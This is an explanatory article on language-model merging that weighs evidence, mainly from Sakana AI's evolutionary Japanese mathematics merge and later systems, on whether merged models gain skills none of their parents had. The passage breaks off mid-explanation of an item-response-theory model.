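# Evidence that merged language models gain skills none of their parent models had

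## How models are merged, and what would count as a new skill

Model merging combines several trained language models into one by doing arithmetic on their internal numbers, usually without any further training. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes a free merging toolkit that can run on a laptop with no graphics processor. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) puts merges at roughly 30% of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Most people who merge models want the convenience of one model that does the work of several. But some merges score higher than every model that went into them. One of these, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, solves school mathematics problems in Japanese far more often than any of its three parents. Whether such a merge has gained a skill that its parents lacked depends on the evidence and on what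 "gaining a skill" means, since the phrase covers at least four different claims.

### Weights, base models and parents

A language model is a long calculation that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Its weights are the numbers by which the calculation multiplies its inputs at each step. A model of ordinary size has billions of weights, and everything it can do depends on their values. Developers first set the weights by pretraining on a huge, general body of text, which produces a base model. Anyone with the weights can then fine-tune the model by training it a little longer on something narrower, such as worked mathematics problems or computer code. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the changes mostly stay within 0.002, though a long further round of pretraining can push them to around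 0.03. A parent model is any model whose weights go into a merge, and the parents are usually all fine-tuned versions of one base model.

The parent models should share a base because merging combines weights position by position, and a given position has to serve the same function in each parent. The order of the units within a network's layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network still computes the same thing. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Two networks that start training from different random weights will settle on unrelated orderings, so averaging them blends unrelated units. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a shared base removes this problem, because pretraining has already given each unit its role and fine-tuning preserves the correspondence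 between the parents' units.

There is a standard way to check whether two networks will average well. Move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the error at each point. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier as the largest rise in error along the way, and calls two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier is about zero. For the halfway point, Song and Zheng also give a bound:

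loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × (distance between the parents)²

Loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Averaging parents whose weights are close together, as they are in fine-tuned versions of one base model, therefore cannot increase the loss much, but the bound gives no reason to expect an improvement.

A shared base is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for a merge to work. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, resolve the mismatch between independently trained networks before joining them. They find almost no barrier between medium-sized language models and a small one between models with billions of weights. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, examined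 22 merges of models with common bases and found that seven collapsed. One of the seven was a plain average of the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. It scored 49.5 across six tests, compared with 68.0 for the base. A score based on both how much the parents' changes differ and how strongly the merge applies them flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the 15 harmless merges.

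### The arithmetic of a merge

The simplest recipe is the weighted average of two parents, A and B:

merge = λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets each parent's share of the merged model. *Model soups* (2022) argued for averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model, which often worked better than the usual practice of keeping the version that scored best on held-out data.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with the changes instead. They define a task vector, τ, as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, and add scaled task vectors back to the base:

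merge = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

A toy model with two weights shows how averaging relates to adding task vectors. The base is (1.0, 2.0), a mathematics parent is (1.4, 1.9) and a Japanese parent is (1.0, 2.5). The plain average of the parents is (1.2, 2.2). Their task vectors are (0.4, −0.1) and (0, 0.5), and adding both in full to the base gives (1.4, 2.4). This keeps all of the mathematics parent's change to the first weight, while the average keeps half. Scaling both task vectors by 0.5 before adding them gives the plain average again, so averaging is a special case of adding task vectors. Other scales can give points that are not on the line between the parents.

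When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image classifiers, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2%. A slight loss on each parent's own task is therefore normal in a successful merge, so a merged model that beats its parents needs an explanation.

Several refinements are meant to reduce the loss. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which has three steps. It resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, picks for each weight the direction (up or down) with the larger total change, and then averages only the changes in that direction. In the toy model, the parents disagree about the second weight, −0.1 against +0.5. TIES discards the −0.1 and keeps the full 0.5, where plain addition would leave 0.4. However, Lee and colleagues found that measures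 of this kind of disagreement, called sign conflict, correlated with merge collapse in the opposite direction from the one expected.

DARE, Yu and colleagues' method, deletes a random fraction p of the changes in each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.9, a change of 0.4 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 4, so its expected value is still 0.4. Each layer sums many products of weights and inputs, so the errors roughly cancel. Fine-tuned models kept most of their performance with 90% of their changes deleted, and in some cases 99%. Sparser task vectors should interfere with each other less when added together. The method fails on models whose weights changed a lot during further pretraining.

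SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, merges two models at a time and avoids the loss of length that averaging can cause. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.71, because the straight line between them cuts inside the circle. SLERP follows the arc instead, so its midpoint keeps the length of 1.

Layer stacking, also called frankenmerging, builds a model by running layers from different parents in sequence without changing their weights, so the result can have more layers than any parent. Goliath-120b, a popular hobbyist model, was made this way. The difficulty is that a layer may receive inputs unlike those it received in training. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, report that swapping even two neighbouring layers within one model lowers its performance, and that rescaling the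 signal between layers helps.

Evolutionary merging chooses the settings for these recipes with an automated search, which tries many settings, scores each resulting model on a set of questions, proposes new settings near the good ones, and keeps the best. Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in their main search over mixing weights. They also searched over layer orders. Two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps allow about 10 to the power 109 arrangements, so they made the problem manageable by laying out the layers in their original order, repeating that sequence three times, and letting the search switch each layer in the result on or off.

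### Four claims about a new skill

Someone who reports that a merge has outgrown its parents may mean any of the following.

1. The merge has a higher average over several tests than any parent.
2. The merge beats every parent on one particular test.
3. The merge solves questions that every parent failed.
4. The merge has an ability that no parent shows under any fair attempt to elicit it.

A higher average is the weakest of these signs of a new skill. Suppose one parent scores 80 on a mathematics test and 60 on a Japanese test, the other scores 60 and 80, and their merge scores 76 on both. The merge averages 76 and each parent averages 70, but the merge scores below the stronger parent on each test. A user may want a model that is good at both, but these scores are not evidence that the merge can do anything new.

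A comparison that leaves out the base model can also make recovered skills look new. Lee and colleagues repaired their collapsed mathematics and coding merge by removing nearly all of the averaged change. The repaired merge averages 67.8 over the six tests, against 61.5 and 64.8 for its parents. It beats both parents on every test except GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where it scores 81.4 and the mathematics parent scores 84.4. But the untouched base model averages 68.0. Fine-tuning had made both parents worse on this mixture of tests, and the repaired merge contains so little of either (its total change is 2.2% of the size of the plain average's) that it is almost the base model again. Shrinking the plain average to the same size, without selecting which changes to keep, gives 68.1. Recovering general skills lost in fine-tuning is still useful, and Crisostomi describes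 it as a recognised use of merging.

A merged model sometimes beats every parent on a single test, which is a stronger result than a better average across tests. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on medical text, with the chat version of Llama 2. Their SLERP merge beat both parents on all six tests they list, three medical and three general, scoring 0.8 to 3.3 points above the better parent. A merge by plain averaging also beat both parents on all six, but a merge by DARE and TIES together beat the better parent on none. The comparison omits the Llama 2 base, so recovery could explain part of the gain.

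In *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) use "constructive interference" for cases where a merged model outperforms the models it was made from, and call the known cases largely anecdotal. They rightly measure success against the base model separately from success against the best single fine-tuned model. But the term covers a higher average score as well as a higher score on one test, and neither shows which questions the merged model answered correctly.

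A merged model can outscore both parents without solving any question that both of them failed, because a test score only counts correct answers. For example, if one parent solves questions 1 to 60 on a 100-question test and the other solves questions 41 to 90, they score 60 and 50. A merged model that solves questions 1 to 80 scores 80, but at least one parent could already solve each of those questions. The merged model's score should therefore be compared with the pooled parent score, the share of questions that at least one parent answers correctly, which is 90% in this example.

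Published results often give totals and no record of individual questions. Even then a simple counting rule can sometimes show that a merge has solved something new:

newly solved questions ≥ merge's correct answers − sum of the parents' correct answers

If the parents solve 20 and 25 questions and the merge solves 52, then the merge solved at least seven that neither parent did. The parents solved at most 45 distinct questions between them, and fewer if their successes overlap. A merge that scores below the parents' sum may also have solved new questions, but the totals cannot show whether it did. For example, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, the medical merge's parents score 35.9 and 38.4, which add up to 74.3, and the merge scores only 39.2.

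With a full record of answers, a better measure is the new-solve rate, which is the share of questions every parent got wrong that the merged model gets right. If the merged model in the imaginary test also solved two of the ten questions that neither parent could do, its new-solve rate would be 20%. This rate can still overstate new skills. On a four-option multiple-choice test, blind guessing would get about a quarter of these questions right. A parent that failed a question once might also have solved it on another attempt, or with the question worded differently.

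This last worry leads to the most demanding claim, that the merge has an ability no parent shows under any fair attempt to elicit it. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, formatting or light training. Suppose a mathematics model solves a problem written in Japanese but replies in English, and the grader accepts only Japanese. The model scores zero. A merge with a Japanese model then answers in Japanese and scores well on questions that every parent "failed". Judged by the number of questions solved, the merge has a new skill. But if the mathematics model would have given the same answers in Japanese when instructed to, the merge has only changed how an existing ability appears.

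A fair attempt to elicit an ability from a parent model can surely include a few worked examples in the prompt, but surely not months of training on the task, since that would teach the ability. There is no sharp line between these, and researchers can reasonably disagree about how much training still counts as light. The base model should be tested too, because Yu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities that a pretrained model already has. One successful attempt refutes the claim that a parent model lacks an ability, while repeated failures make the claim more credible but can't quite establish it, since it covers every fair attempt.

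Two sources of error can inflate the scores behind any of the four claims. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, lets a model score well from memory. Akiba and colleagues could not rely on GSM8K's training problems to judge their merges because the open mathematics models had already trained on them. The selection effect is the inflation caused by choosing the best of many candidates on the same test. If a hundred merges each have a true accuracy of 50%, and chance affects their scores independently on a test of 100 questions, the best of them will score 60% or more over nine times in ten.

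There are three possible explanations for why some merged models outperform their parents. One is that combining the weights creates skills that no parent had. Another is that merging brings together skills that different parents already had, or uncovers skills that fine-tuning or an awkward output format had hidden. The most sceptical is that much of the gain comes from contaminated tests and from people or search programs selecting the merges that score highest.

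## The view that merging creates new skills: the Japanese mathematics model

The strongest case that merging creates skills comes from Sakana AI, which wrote of "new emergent combined capabilities that had not previously existed" when it announced its Japanese mathematics model (Sakana AI, 2024). "Emergent" here means present in the merged model but absent from its parent models. The company's researchers first tried to merge Japanese and mathematics models by hand but couldn't find settings that worked, and they got a good merge only by using an automated search. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the study in January 2025.

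Solving a mathematics problem written in Japanese requires both understanding Japanese and reasoning well, so a model that is good at only one will fail. On this view, if a merge of two such models solves problems that both fail, it can do something neither could, even if it got its Japanese and its reasoning from them.

### Three parents and a thousand trials

Akiba and colleagues started from three models with about seven billion weights each, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma is a general Japanese model. WizardMath and Abel are English models with extra training in mathematics. The test was MGSM-JA, a Japanese translation of the first 250 questions in the GSM8K test set. Each model had one attempt at each question, with no worked examples in the prompt, and an answer counted as correct if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese.

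Scoring the search's candidates on MGSM-JA would have fitted the merge to the test, so the search needed other questions. Because contamination ruled out GSM8K's training questions, Akiba and colleagues translated the 1,069 GSM8K test questions that are not in MGSM-JA and ran the search on those.

The main search tuned DARE-TIES, which applies DARE and then TIES. Each parent had two settings, its density (the share of its changes kept after random deletion) and its weight (the number that multiplies the remaining changes), so three parents gave six numbers to choose. The algorithm that chose them, CMA-ES, draws each batch of settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the settings that did well. With six numbers the default batch is nine, so the 1,000 trials came to about 110 rounds. The researchers kept the model with the highest accuracy on the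 1,069 questions and, according to Sakana AI, ran it on the test questions once.

The design is careful because the search never used the test questions, and six numbers are far too few to store the answers to a thousand problems. They are also too few to have taught the merged model any mathematics. The search could only find a combination of existing weights that worked well together, so any new skill must have come from combining them.

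The winning combination adds up the parents' changes more than it averages them, since the three weights are similar and their sum is close to 2. Shisa Gamma received by far the highest density (the share of a parent's changes that is kept). Its developers had built it on a model with 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of further Japanese pretraining, and DARE tends to fail on models trained this way. The search seems to have avoided the problem by deleting fewer of Shisa Gamma's changes.

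A second search stacked layers from two models at a time. It could fill or leave empty 192 positions, and ran for 100 rounds of 128 candidates. The researchers held back 200 of the 1,069 questions to decide which snapshot to keep. They then added the finished weight merge to the pool of parents and stacked again, getting the best result when they combined it with Shisa Gamma. For stacking, they tried every pairing and order of models and reported the best scores, so these scores may include some selection effect that the weight merge's score does not.

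### The scores

The table gives two scores on the Japanese mathematics problems. The first is the main result. The second comes from a standard suite of nine Japanese tasks, which includes the same problems but uses different prompts and adds worked examples. The last column is the average over all nine tasks.

| Model | MGSM-JA, main scoring (%) | Correct out of 250 | MGSM-JA, suite scoring (%) | General Japanese average |
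|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 2.0 | 5 | 20.4 | 55.7 |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 9.6 | 24 | 29.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics parent) | 18.4 | 46 | 38.8 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics parent) | 30.0 | 75 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Weight merge of all three | 52.0 | 130 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer stack of Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4 | 91 | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Weight merge stacked with Shisa Gamma | 55.2 | 138 | 40.0 | 66.2 |

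On the main scoring, the weight merge beats its best parent by 22 points. It scores about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (50.4), far above Llama 2 with 70 billion weights (18.0), and well below GPT-4 (78.8).

The test has only 250 questions, but that is enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the weight merge and Abel. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval for the weight merge is roughly 46% to 58%. Its lead over Abel is about five times the standard error of the difference. The other comparisons provide much weaker evidence. The layer stack leads Abel by 16 questions, around one and a half standard errors, and the combined model leads the plain weight merge by eight questions, which is too few to show whether stacking improved the weight merge.

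The weight merge has a smaller lead in the suite scores, where the models are given worked examples. Shisa Gamma's score triples and WizardMath's doubles, while the weight merge's barely changes. Its lead over the best parent falls from 22 points to 11.2, which is still about two and a half standard errors. The combined model, which scored highest under the main rules, drops to 40.0, just above WizardMath's 38.8. The weight merge is therefore the more reliable result, though perhaps half of its original lead depends on how the researchers put the questions.

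Akiba and colleagues were also surprised that the merge averaged 70.5 on the general Japanese test suite, against 66.1 for its best parent, although the search optimised only for mathematics. Roughly half of that gain comes from the suite's mathematics problems, without which the averages are 73.1 and 70.6. Much of the rest comes from two tasks, reading comprehension (89.5 for the merge, 73.9 for Shisa Gamma) and quiz questions (77.7 and 68.0). The merge beats all three parents on both. But the older Japanese model from which Shisa Gamma was fine-tuned scores 90.6 and 89.5 on them, so the merge has recovered part of what fine-tuning lost, which is useful but hardly a new skill.

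### Other settings and other parents

Merging the same three models with ordinary settings works much less well. With values from a popular tutorial, TIES produced a model that scored 4.4 on the main scoring, below every parent. Untuned layer stacking of Abel and Shisa Gamma scored 0.0 because the resulting model could not produce meaningful text. Untuned DARE-TIES scored 35.2, leading Abel by 13 questions, which chance could explain. This result is the most informative because the search later tuned the same recipe to 52.0, and the clear gain appeared only then.

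Someone who thinks that merging creates skills can explain the need for a search by saying that good combinations exist but are rare and unintuitive. A sceptic will reply that searching through a thousand candidates is also a good way to find flukes. One answer is that the merge was tested on held-out questions. Another is that the result held up when Akiba and colleagues replaced WizardMath with Arithmo2, a mathematics model under a freer licence. A new search then produced a merge that scored 52.4.

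They also added models unrelated to the task, including German, Spanish, Korean and Arabic models and a biomedical one. For these runs they rescaled the weights to handle the extra parents. With rescaling alone, the original merge scored 50.0. Adding one or two irrelevant models gave 46.8, four gave 48.4, and eight gave 40.8, which is still more than ten points above Abel. The search evidently doesn't need a perfect choice of parents, although a person still had to include the three relevant models.

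The best model that the researchers fine-tuned on the 1,069 questions used in the search reached only 43.2, so the search is not merely an indirect way of training on those questions.

### Counting the newly solved problems

All of this supports the claim that the merge beats every parent on a particular test. The stronger claim is that it solves problems every parent failed. By the counting rule, totals alone prove this only if the merge has more correct answers than its parents put together. The parents have 24 + 46 + 75 = 145 correct answers, the weight merge has 130, and the combined model has 138. Neither model exceeds 145, so the totals don't prove that either one solved a problem every parent failed.

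The scores make it likely that the merged model solved some questions that none of its parents did. If it solved nothing new, its parents must have solved at least 130 different questions between them to account for its 130 correct answers, so at most 15 of their 145 successes could be repeats. If the parents' successes were independent of each other, they would be expected to cover only about 121 questions. Real models usually overlap more than that, because an easy problem tends to be easy for all of them, and more overlap would mean the merged model solved more new questions. This is an estimate, however, and parents with unusually complementary strengths could have solved all 130 questions between them.

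The direct evidence is a chart by Akiba and colleagues showing which problems each of five models solved. On the first 15 problems, the merged models show much the same pattern of successes as their parents. Between problems 20 and 30, the merged models solve problems that "stumped" the parents, which the researchers call "emergent capabilities". So new solves did occur at the 7B scale. But the researchers picked out this stretch of about ten problems as an illustration, so it doesn't give a rate of new solves, and they report no total for all 250 problems.

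The researchers' experiment with larger models gives firmer numbers. They merged two fine-tuned versions of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. ELYZA, a Japanese model, scored 13.2, and MetaMath, an English mathematics model, scored 8.0. The base model scored 2.8. Merging the weights produced a score of 31.2, the better of two layer stacks scored 23.2, and the two methods together scored 34.0.

The parents solved 33 and 20 problems, so together they solved at most 53 different ones. The weight merge solved 78, including at least 25 that both parents failed. If the parents solved none of the same problems, they both failed 197, and the new-solve rate is at least 25 out of 197, or almost 13%. Any overlap would raise this minimum. By the same calculation, the layer stack solved at least five problems that both parents failed, and the combined model solved at least 32. The answers are free-form numbers,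 so blind guessing would rarely succeed.

This is the study's best evidence that a merge solved something new, but it holds only under the main scoring. Under the suite's scoring, MetaMath solves 43 of the problems and ELYZA 45, so together they could cover as many as 88. The weight merge solves 62 and the combined model 77, so these totals don't prove that either one solved a problem both parents missed. A parent may well be able to solve some of the 25 or more problems when shown how to answer. Akiba and colleagues found cases where MetaMath had reasoned correctly but replied in English, which the main scoring marks as wrong.

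In other cases, MetaMath reasoned in Japanese but misread the problem or made an error, and the layer stack got it right. These cases fit the idea of a new combined skill better. But the stack also seems to have gained because the search left out one of MetaMath's layers near the start of the path. When the researchers deleted only that layer from the original MetaMath, its score rose from 8.0 to 10. The order of the models also mattered. Stacking the Japanese model's layers first gave a score of 12.8, slightly below the Japanese model alone.

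Two worked problems show what a combined skill might look like and where its limits are. One gives the dates of Risshun, the first day of spring in the traditional calendar, in two successive years and asks for the sum of the months and days of Setsubun, which falls the day before. The merged model subtracted a day from each date and correctly answered 9. Shisa Gamma applied the custom but got the second date wrong, then tried to add the dates as if the result were a date. WizardMath, given the question in English, treated Setsubun and Risshun as the same day and answered 11. Machine translation followed by an English mathematics model would therefore have failed on this problem, which is a good point in favour of merging. But this is a single chosen example, and the comparison omits Abel, the strongest parent.

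The other problem asks for the total inner volume of three boxes with walls one inch thick. The merged model calculated the outer volume, subtracted a small amount for the walls and answered 351 cubic inches. The correct answer is 72, which WizardMath gave when asked in English. Here one parent had the required skill, but the merged model failed to apply it in Japanese.

### A merge that describes pictures

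Akiba and colleagues also applied merging to a vision-language model, which has an encoder that processes the picture, a language model that writes the answer, and a small network that connects them. They merged the language model in LLaVA 1.6, an English-centred vision-language model, with Shisa Gamma, and left the encoder and connecting network unchanged. Both language models descend from Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma handles only text, so LLaVA is the only parent that could be tested on images.

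One test had 500 questions about everyday images. The other, which the researchers made with help from GPT-4V, had 50 questions about 42 images, many of Japanese subjects. Both tests used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Answers not in Japanese got zero. LLaVA scored 14.3 on the large test and 41.1 on the small one. The weight merge scored 19.7 and 51.2, the layer stack 16.8 and 46.5, and the combined model 20.4 and 47.6.

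When shown a photograph of carp streamers, LLaVA made up a Japanese name for them, while the merged model gave the correct one, *koinobori*. The merged model also called a green traffic light "blue", as Japanese speakers do. Neither parent could have done this alone, because one lacked the knowledge and the other could not process images.

These results are weaker evidence than the mathematics ones. The small test has only fifty questions, and overlap of wording is a crude measure of whether an answer is right. An untuned TIES merge also scored 46.5 on that test, the same as the layer stack found by search. Untuned DARE-TIES, the best of the ordinary recipes for mathematics, produced a model that scored below LLaVA on both tests (9.4 and 36.0). How well a recipe works evidently depends on the models and the task.

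### The wider claim and the later merges

Akiba and colleagues suggest that "emergent generalization" of the kind they saw on the Japanese suite might be the key to the next advances in AI. They also suggest that governments and large institutions could evolve cheap prototypes from open models before paying to train their own. In the longer term, they imagine swarms of models that improve themselves by continually producing new members. They concede that their merged models inherit the parents' limitations and sometimes give answers that lack logical coherence.

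Sakana AI has since built several systems on the same idea. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, CycleQD. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B into three experts, one each for coding, database queries and operating-system tasks, then evolved merges of them over 1,200 generations. The final model scored 76.4 on coding, compared with 70.4 for the best expert, and 42.6 on operating-system tasks, compared with 30.4. On databases it scored 38.2, below the expert's 42.4.

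The more striking result in that study came from a baseline, a plain average of the three experts' task vectors with no search, which scored 72.9 on coding and the same 42.6 on operating-system tasks. Its twelve-point lead over the best expert on operating-system tasks therefore didn't come from selecting the best-scoring merge. It also beat a model trained on all three experts' data together, which scored 36.7. This is good evidence that simple merging can improve a skill beyond every parent's level. The counting rule can't show whether the merged model solved new problems, because the three experts' scores on those tasks add up to 79.6. The researchers had also removed beforehand the problems that neither the experts nor OpenAI's GPT models could solve.

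Kuroki and colleagues nonetheless argue that merging alone is limited. A merge is a weighted sum of its parents' changes, and so is a merge of merges. They therefore expect such models to stay within the "convex region" of the experts' performance, roughly the range covered by mixtures of the experts' scores. Their own plain average is a counterexample on two of the three tasks. A network's output does not change in proportion to its weights, so averaging the weights of several models need not average their scores.

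CycleQD also mutates its merged models to escape the supposed limit. It splits each block of a merged model's task vector into basic components and randomly strengthens or weakens them. Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* presents this step as a way to explore possibilities beyond what the parents could do. In a comparison that held the rest of the method fixed, the mutation raised the average over the three tasks from 49.4 to 51.7, while ordinary random noise lowered it to 48.5. But it also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a mutated model's new skill can't be attributed to merging alone.

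The same difficulty affects the boldest result in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025). The paper's system, M2N2, keeps a collection of models and repeatedly merges pairs of them. For each merge, it picks a random point in the list of weights and blends the two parents in different proportions before and after that point. To keep the collection varied, M2N2 divides a fixed amount of credit for each training question among the models that solve it, so a model gains most by solving questions that others fail. It also tends to pair a model with a partner that is strong where the model is weak.

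M2N2 evolved a good classifier of handwritten digits from small networks with random weights, none of which could usefully read digits. This apparently new skill did not come from merging alone, because random noise also altered the weights and networks were selected using the known answers, which together with merging amounts to a form of training. When Abrantes and colleagues started instead from two trained networks, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, they left out the noise, and the merged networks could draw on their parents' skills.

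Their language-model result is weaker evidence that merging creates new skills. They merged a mathematics model with an agent trained for online shopping and other interactive tasks. The merged model averaged 63.49 over a mathematics test (GSM8K) and a shopping test, against 47.59 for the parent with the higher average. It can do both jobs, but it scored below the specialist on each test: 40.16 against 74.22 on GSM8K, a drop of nearly half, and 86.81 against 88.88 on shopping.

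M2N2's advantage was clearer with image generators. Abrantes and colleagues merged one model that takes Japanese prompts with three that work mainly in English, using only Japanese captions in the search. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the merged model scored 13.21 and the best parent scored 18.20. The merged model also understood English prompts, which the researchers call an "emergent bilingual ability". Three of the parents were already strong in English, so the ability to read it is not new. But the merged model was more consistent across the two languages than any parent. Over 100 pairs of captions, the similarity between its Japanese-prompted and English-prompted pictures was 0.787, compared with 0.701 for the best parent.

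*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of newly solved tasks. Its system, AC/DC, evolves merges and tasks together. A large model writes new tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how well the merges perform. Starting from three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, AC/DC produced merges that solved 153 tasks that all three starting models had failed. Only 23 of the 1,117 tasks were solved by a starting model but by none of the merges. With models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, however, the merges gained 100 tasks and lost 149.

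These counts are the right kind of evidence, but they are much weaker than they look. The system selected its merges for success on tasks from the same pool, mutated their weights, and dropped tasks that no model in the current population could solve. Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one published example, from the Qwen2.5 family, the instructions were to give a probability with no explanation. The mathematics parent gave only an answer, which was wrong, while the merge wrote out its working despite the instructions and got the answer right.

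Another example from the same family is a proof of Bertrand's postulate, which states that there is always a prime number between n and 2n. Dai and colleagues count the merged model's proof as correct, but it is wrong because it assumes that a certain large number must have a prime factor in that range. For n = 3, that number is 2 × 3! − 1 = 11, which is itself prime and lies outside the range from 3 to 6.

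Dai and colleagues write that AC/DC finds emergent skills mainly by recombining models and that it is "bounded by the initial seed models' capabilities". To get past that bound, they propose mutation and further fine-tuning, which change the weights in ways that merging alone does not.

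## The view that merging joins or releases skills the parents already had

Dai and colleagues remark that their merges stay within the abilities of the starting models, which suggests a more modest reading of such results. On this reading, the Japanese mathematics model's skills in mathematics and Japanese were all already present in one parent or another. The merge may have joined two skills, such as one parent's grasp of Japanese and another's arithmetic, or released a skill that a parent had but did not show. This would explain how a search that taught the model no mathematics could produce a score of 52 from much weaker parents.

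### The rule that answers must be in Japanese

Akiba and colleagues report that WizardMath scores 83.2 on GSM8K in English but only 18.4 on MGSM-JA. The Japanese questions are translated from GSM8K, so the mathematics is no harder. MetaMath, the mathematics parent in the merge of larger models, scores 72.3 on the English test and 8.0 on the Japanese one.

Under the main scoring, a model gets zero whether it misunderstands a Japanese question or solves it but writes the solution in English. This rule is sensible for a product for Japanese users, but it makes the parents' scores a poor guide to their mathematical ability. A second score based only on the final number would have shown how many of WizardMath's failures were only failures to write in Japanese.

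The rule probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In both of the worked problems that Akiba and colleagues printed, WizardMath replied in English to a question in Japanese, so it would have scored zero whatever number it gave. But its numbers were also wrong. It answered 2 instead of 9 to the Setsubun question, and 288 to the question about the boxes, which it got right when asked in English. WizardMath seems to reason less well from Japanese text, as well as failing to write in Japanese.

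The base model, Mistral 7B, gives a clearer sign of hidden ability. It solves 51 of the 250 problems under the suite's scoring, which includes worked examples, but only five under the main scoring. A few examples cannot have taught it grade-school mathematics, so the main scoring must have missed most of what it could do.

### What the layer stack fixed

This view fits both kinds of MetaMath failure that the larger layer stack fixed. Turning correct English reasoning into Japanese only releases a skill MetaMath already had, while avoiding misreadings with the help of layers from the Japanese model looks more like joining the parents' skills. Akiba and colleagues don't count the problems of each kind, so it is unknown how much of the gain came only from the change of language.

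MetaMath improved slightly after losing one layer, which has been taken as evidence that stacking works partly by removing operations that are redundant or harmful for the task. The idea is plausible, but MetaMath solved only five more problems out of 250, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The stack beat both parents under the main scoring, but under the suite's scoring, which used different prompts, it solved only 6.4% of the problems, against 17.2% for MetaMath and 18.0% for the Japanese parent, ELYZA. A robust new ability should survive a change of prompt, so the stack seems mostly to have fixed how MetaMath responded to one set of prompts. The weight merges beat their parents under both scorings, so this criticism is weaker for them.

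### Fine-tuning as a test of elicitation

If a mathematics parent already has the skill, a little training on Japanese problems should bring it out. Akiba and colleagues ran this test, although their purpose was to compare merging with fine-tuning on the same data. They trained each of the three smaller parents for three passes over the 1,069 translated questions that the search had used. They tried three learning rates and used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

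| Parent | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4 | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0 | 40.0 | 36.4 |

WizardMath gained 24.8 points, about three quarters of the gap between its original score and the merge's 52.0. Shisa Gamma, a rough control, reached only 20.8 after training on the same questions. Training on them alone can't account for most of the mathematical ability WizardMath then showed, so WizardMath must have had much of it already.

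This leaves 8.8 points, or 22 problems, for merging to explain, which is about two standard errors. Merging may explain less than that, because one short round of training gives only a lower limit on what a parent can do. More Japanese practice or a better prompt might have brought out more of the ability behind WizardMath's English score of 83.2. But the training questions came from the same source as the test, so some of WizardMath's gain may be new learning rather than ability it already had.

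The merge also did better at general Japanese than WizardMath did after further training. It averaged 70.5 on the general Japanese suite, while WizardMath's average fell from 60.1 to 55.9 with LoRA and to 43.4 with full fine-tuning. Light training got WizardMath to do mathematics in Japanese but somewhat weakened its general Japanese, whereas the merge could draw on Shisa Gamma's Japanese ability.

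A better comparison would be with the base model trained on all the parents' data together. If that model did as well as the merge, merging would be a substitute for joint training that takes less compute. Akiba and colleagues couldn't run this comparison because the developers of WizardMath and Abel had not released their training data, and the Japanese pretraining behind Shisa Gamma would have taken more than 10,000 GPU hours. Running it requires parent models whose training the researchers control.

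### How joining alone can beat both parents

A merge can outscore both parents without being better than the stronger parent on any single question. An equation from Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, shows how, although their aim was to make evolutionary merging cheap enough for one consumer graphics card. They test each candidate on a small random sample of questions and predict its results on the others with item response theory, a statistical method used in designing exams such as the SAT:

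chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a·g))

Here g lists the strengths of the model's abilities, a lists how much the question draws on each of them, and b is the question's difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities:

g(merge) = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂

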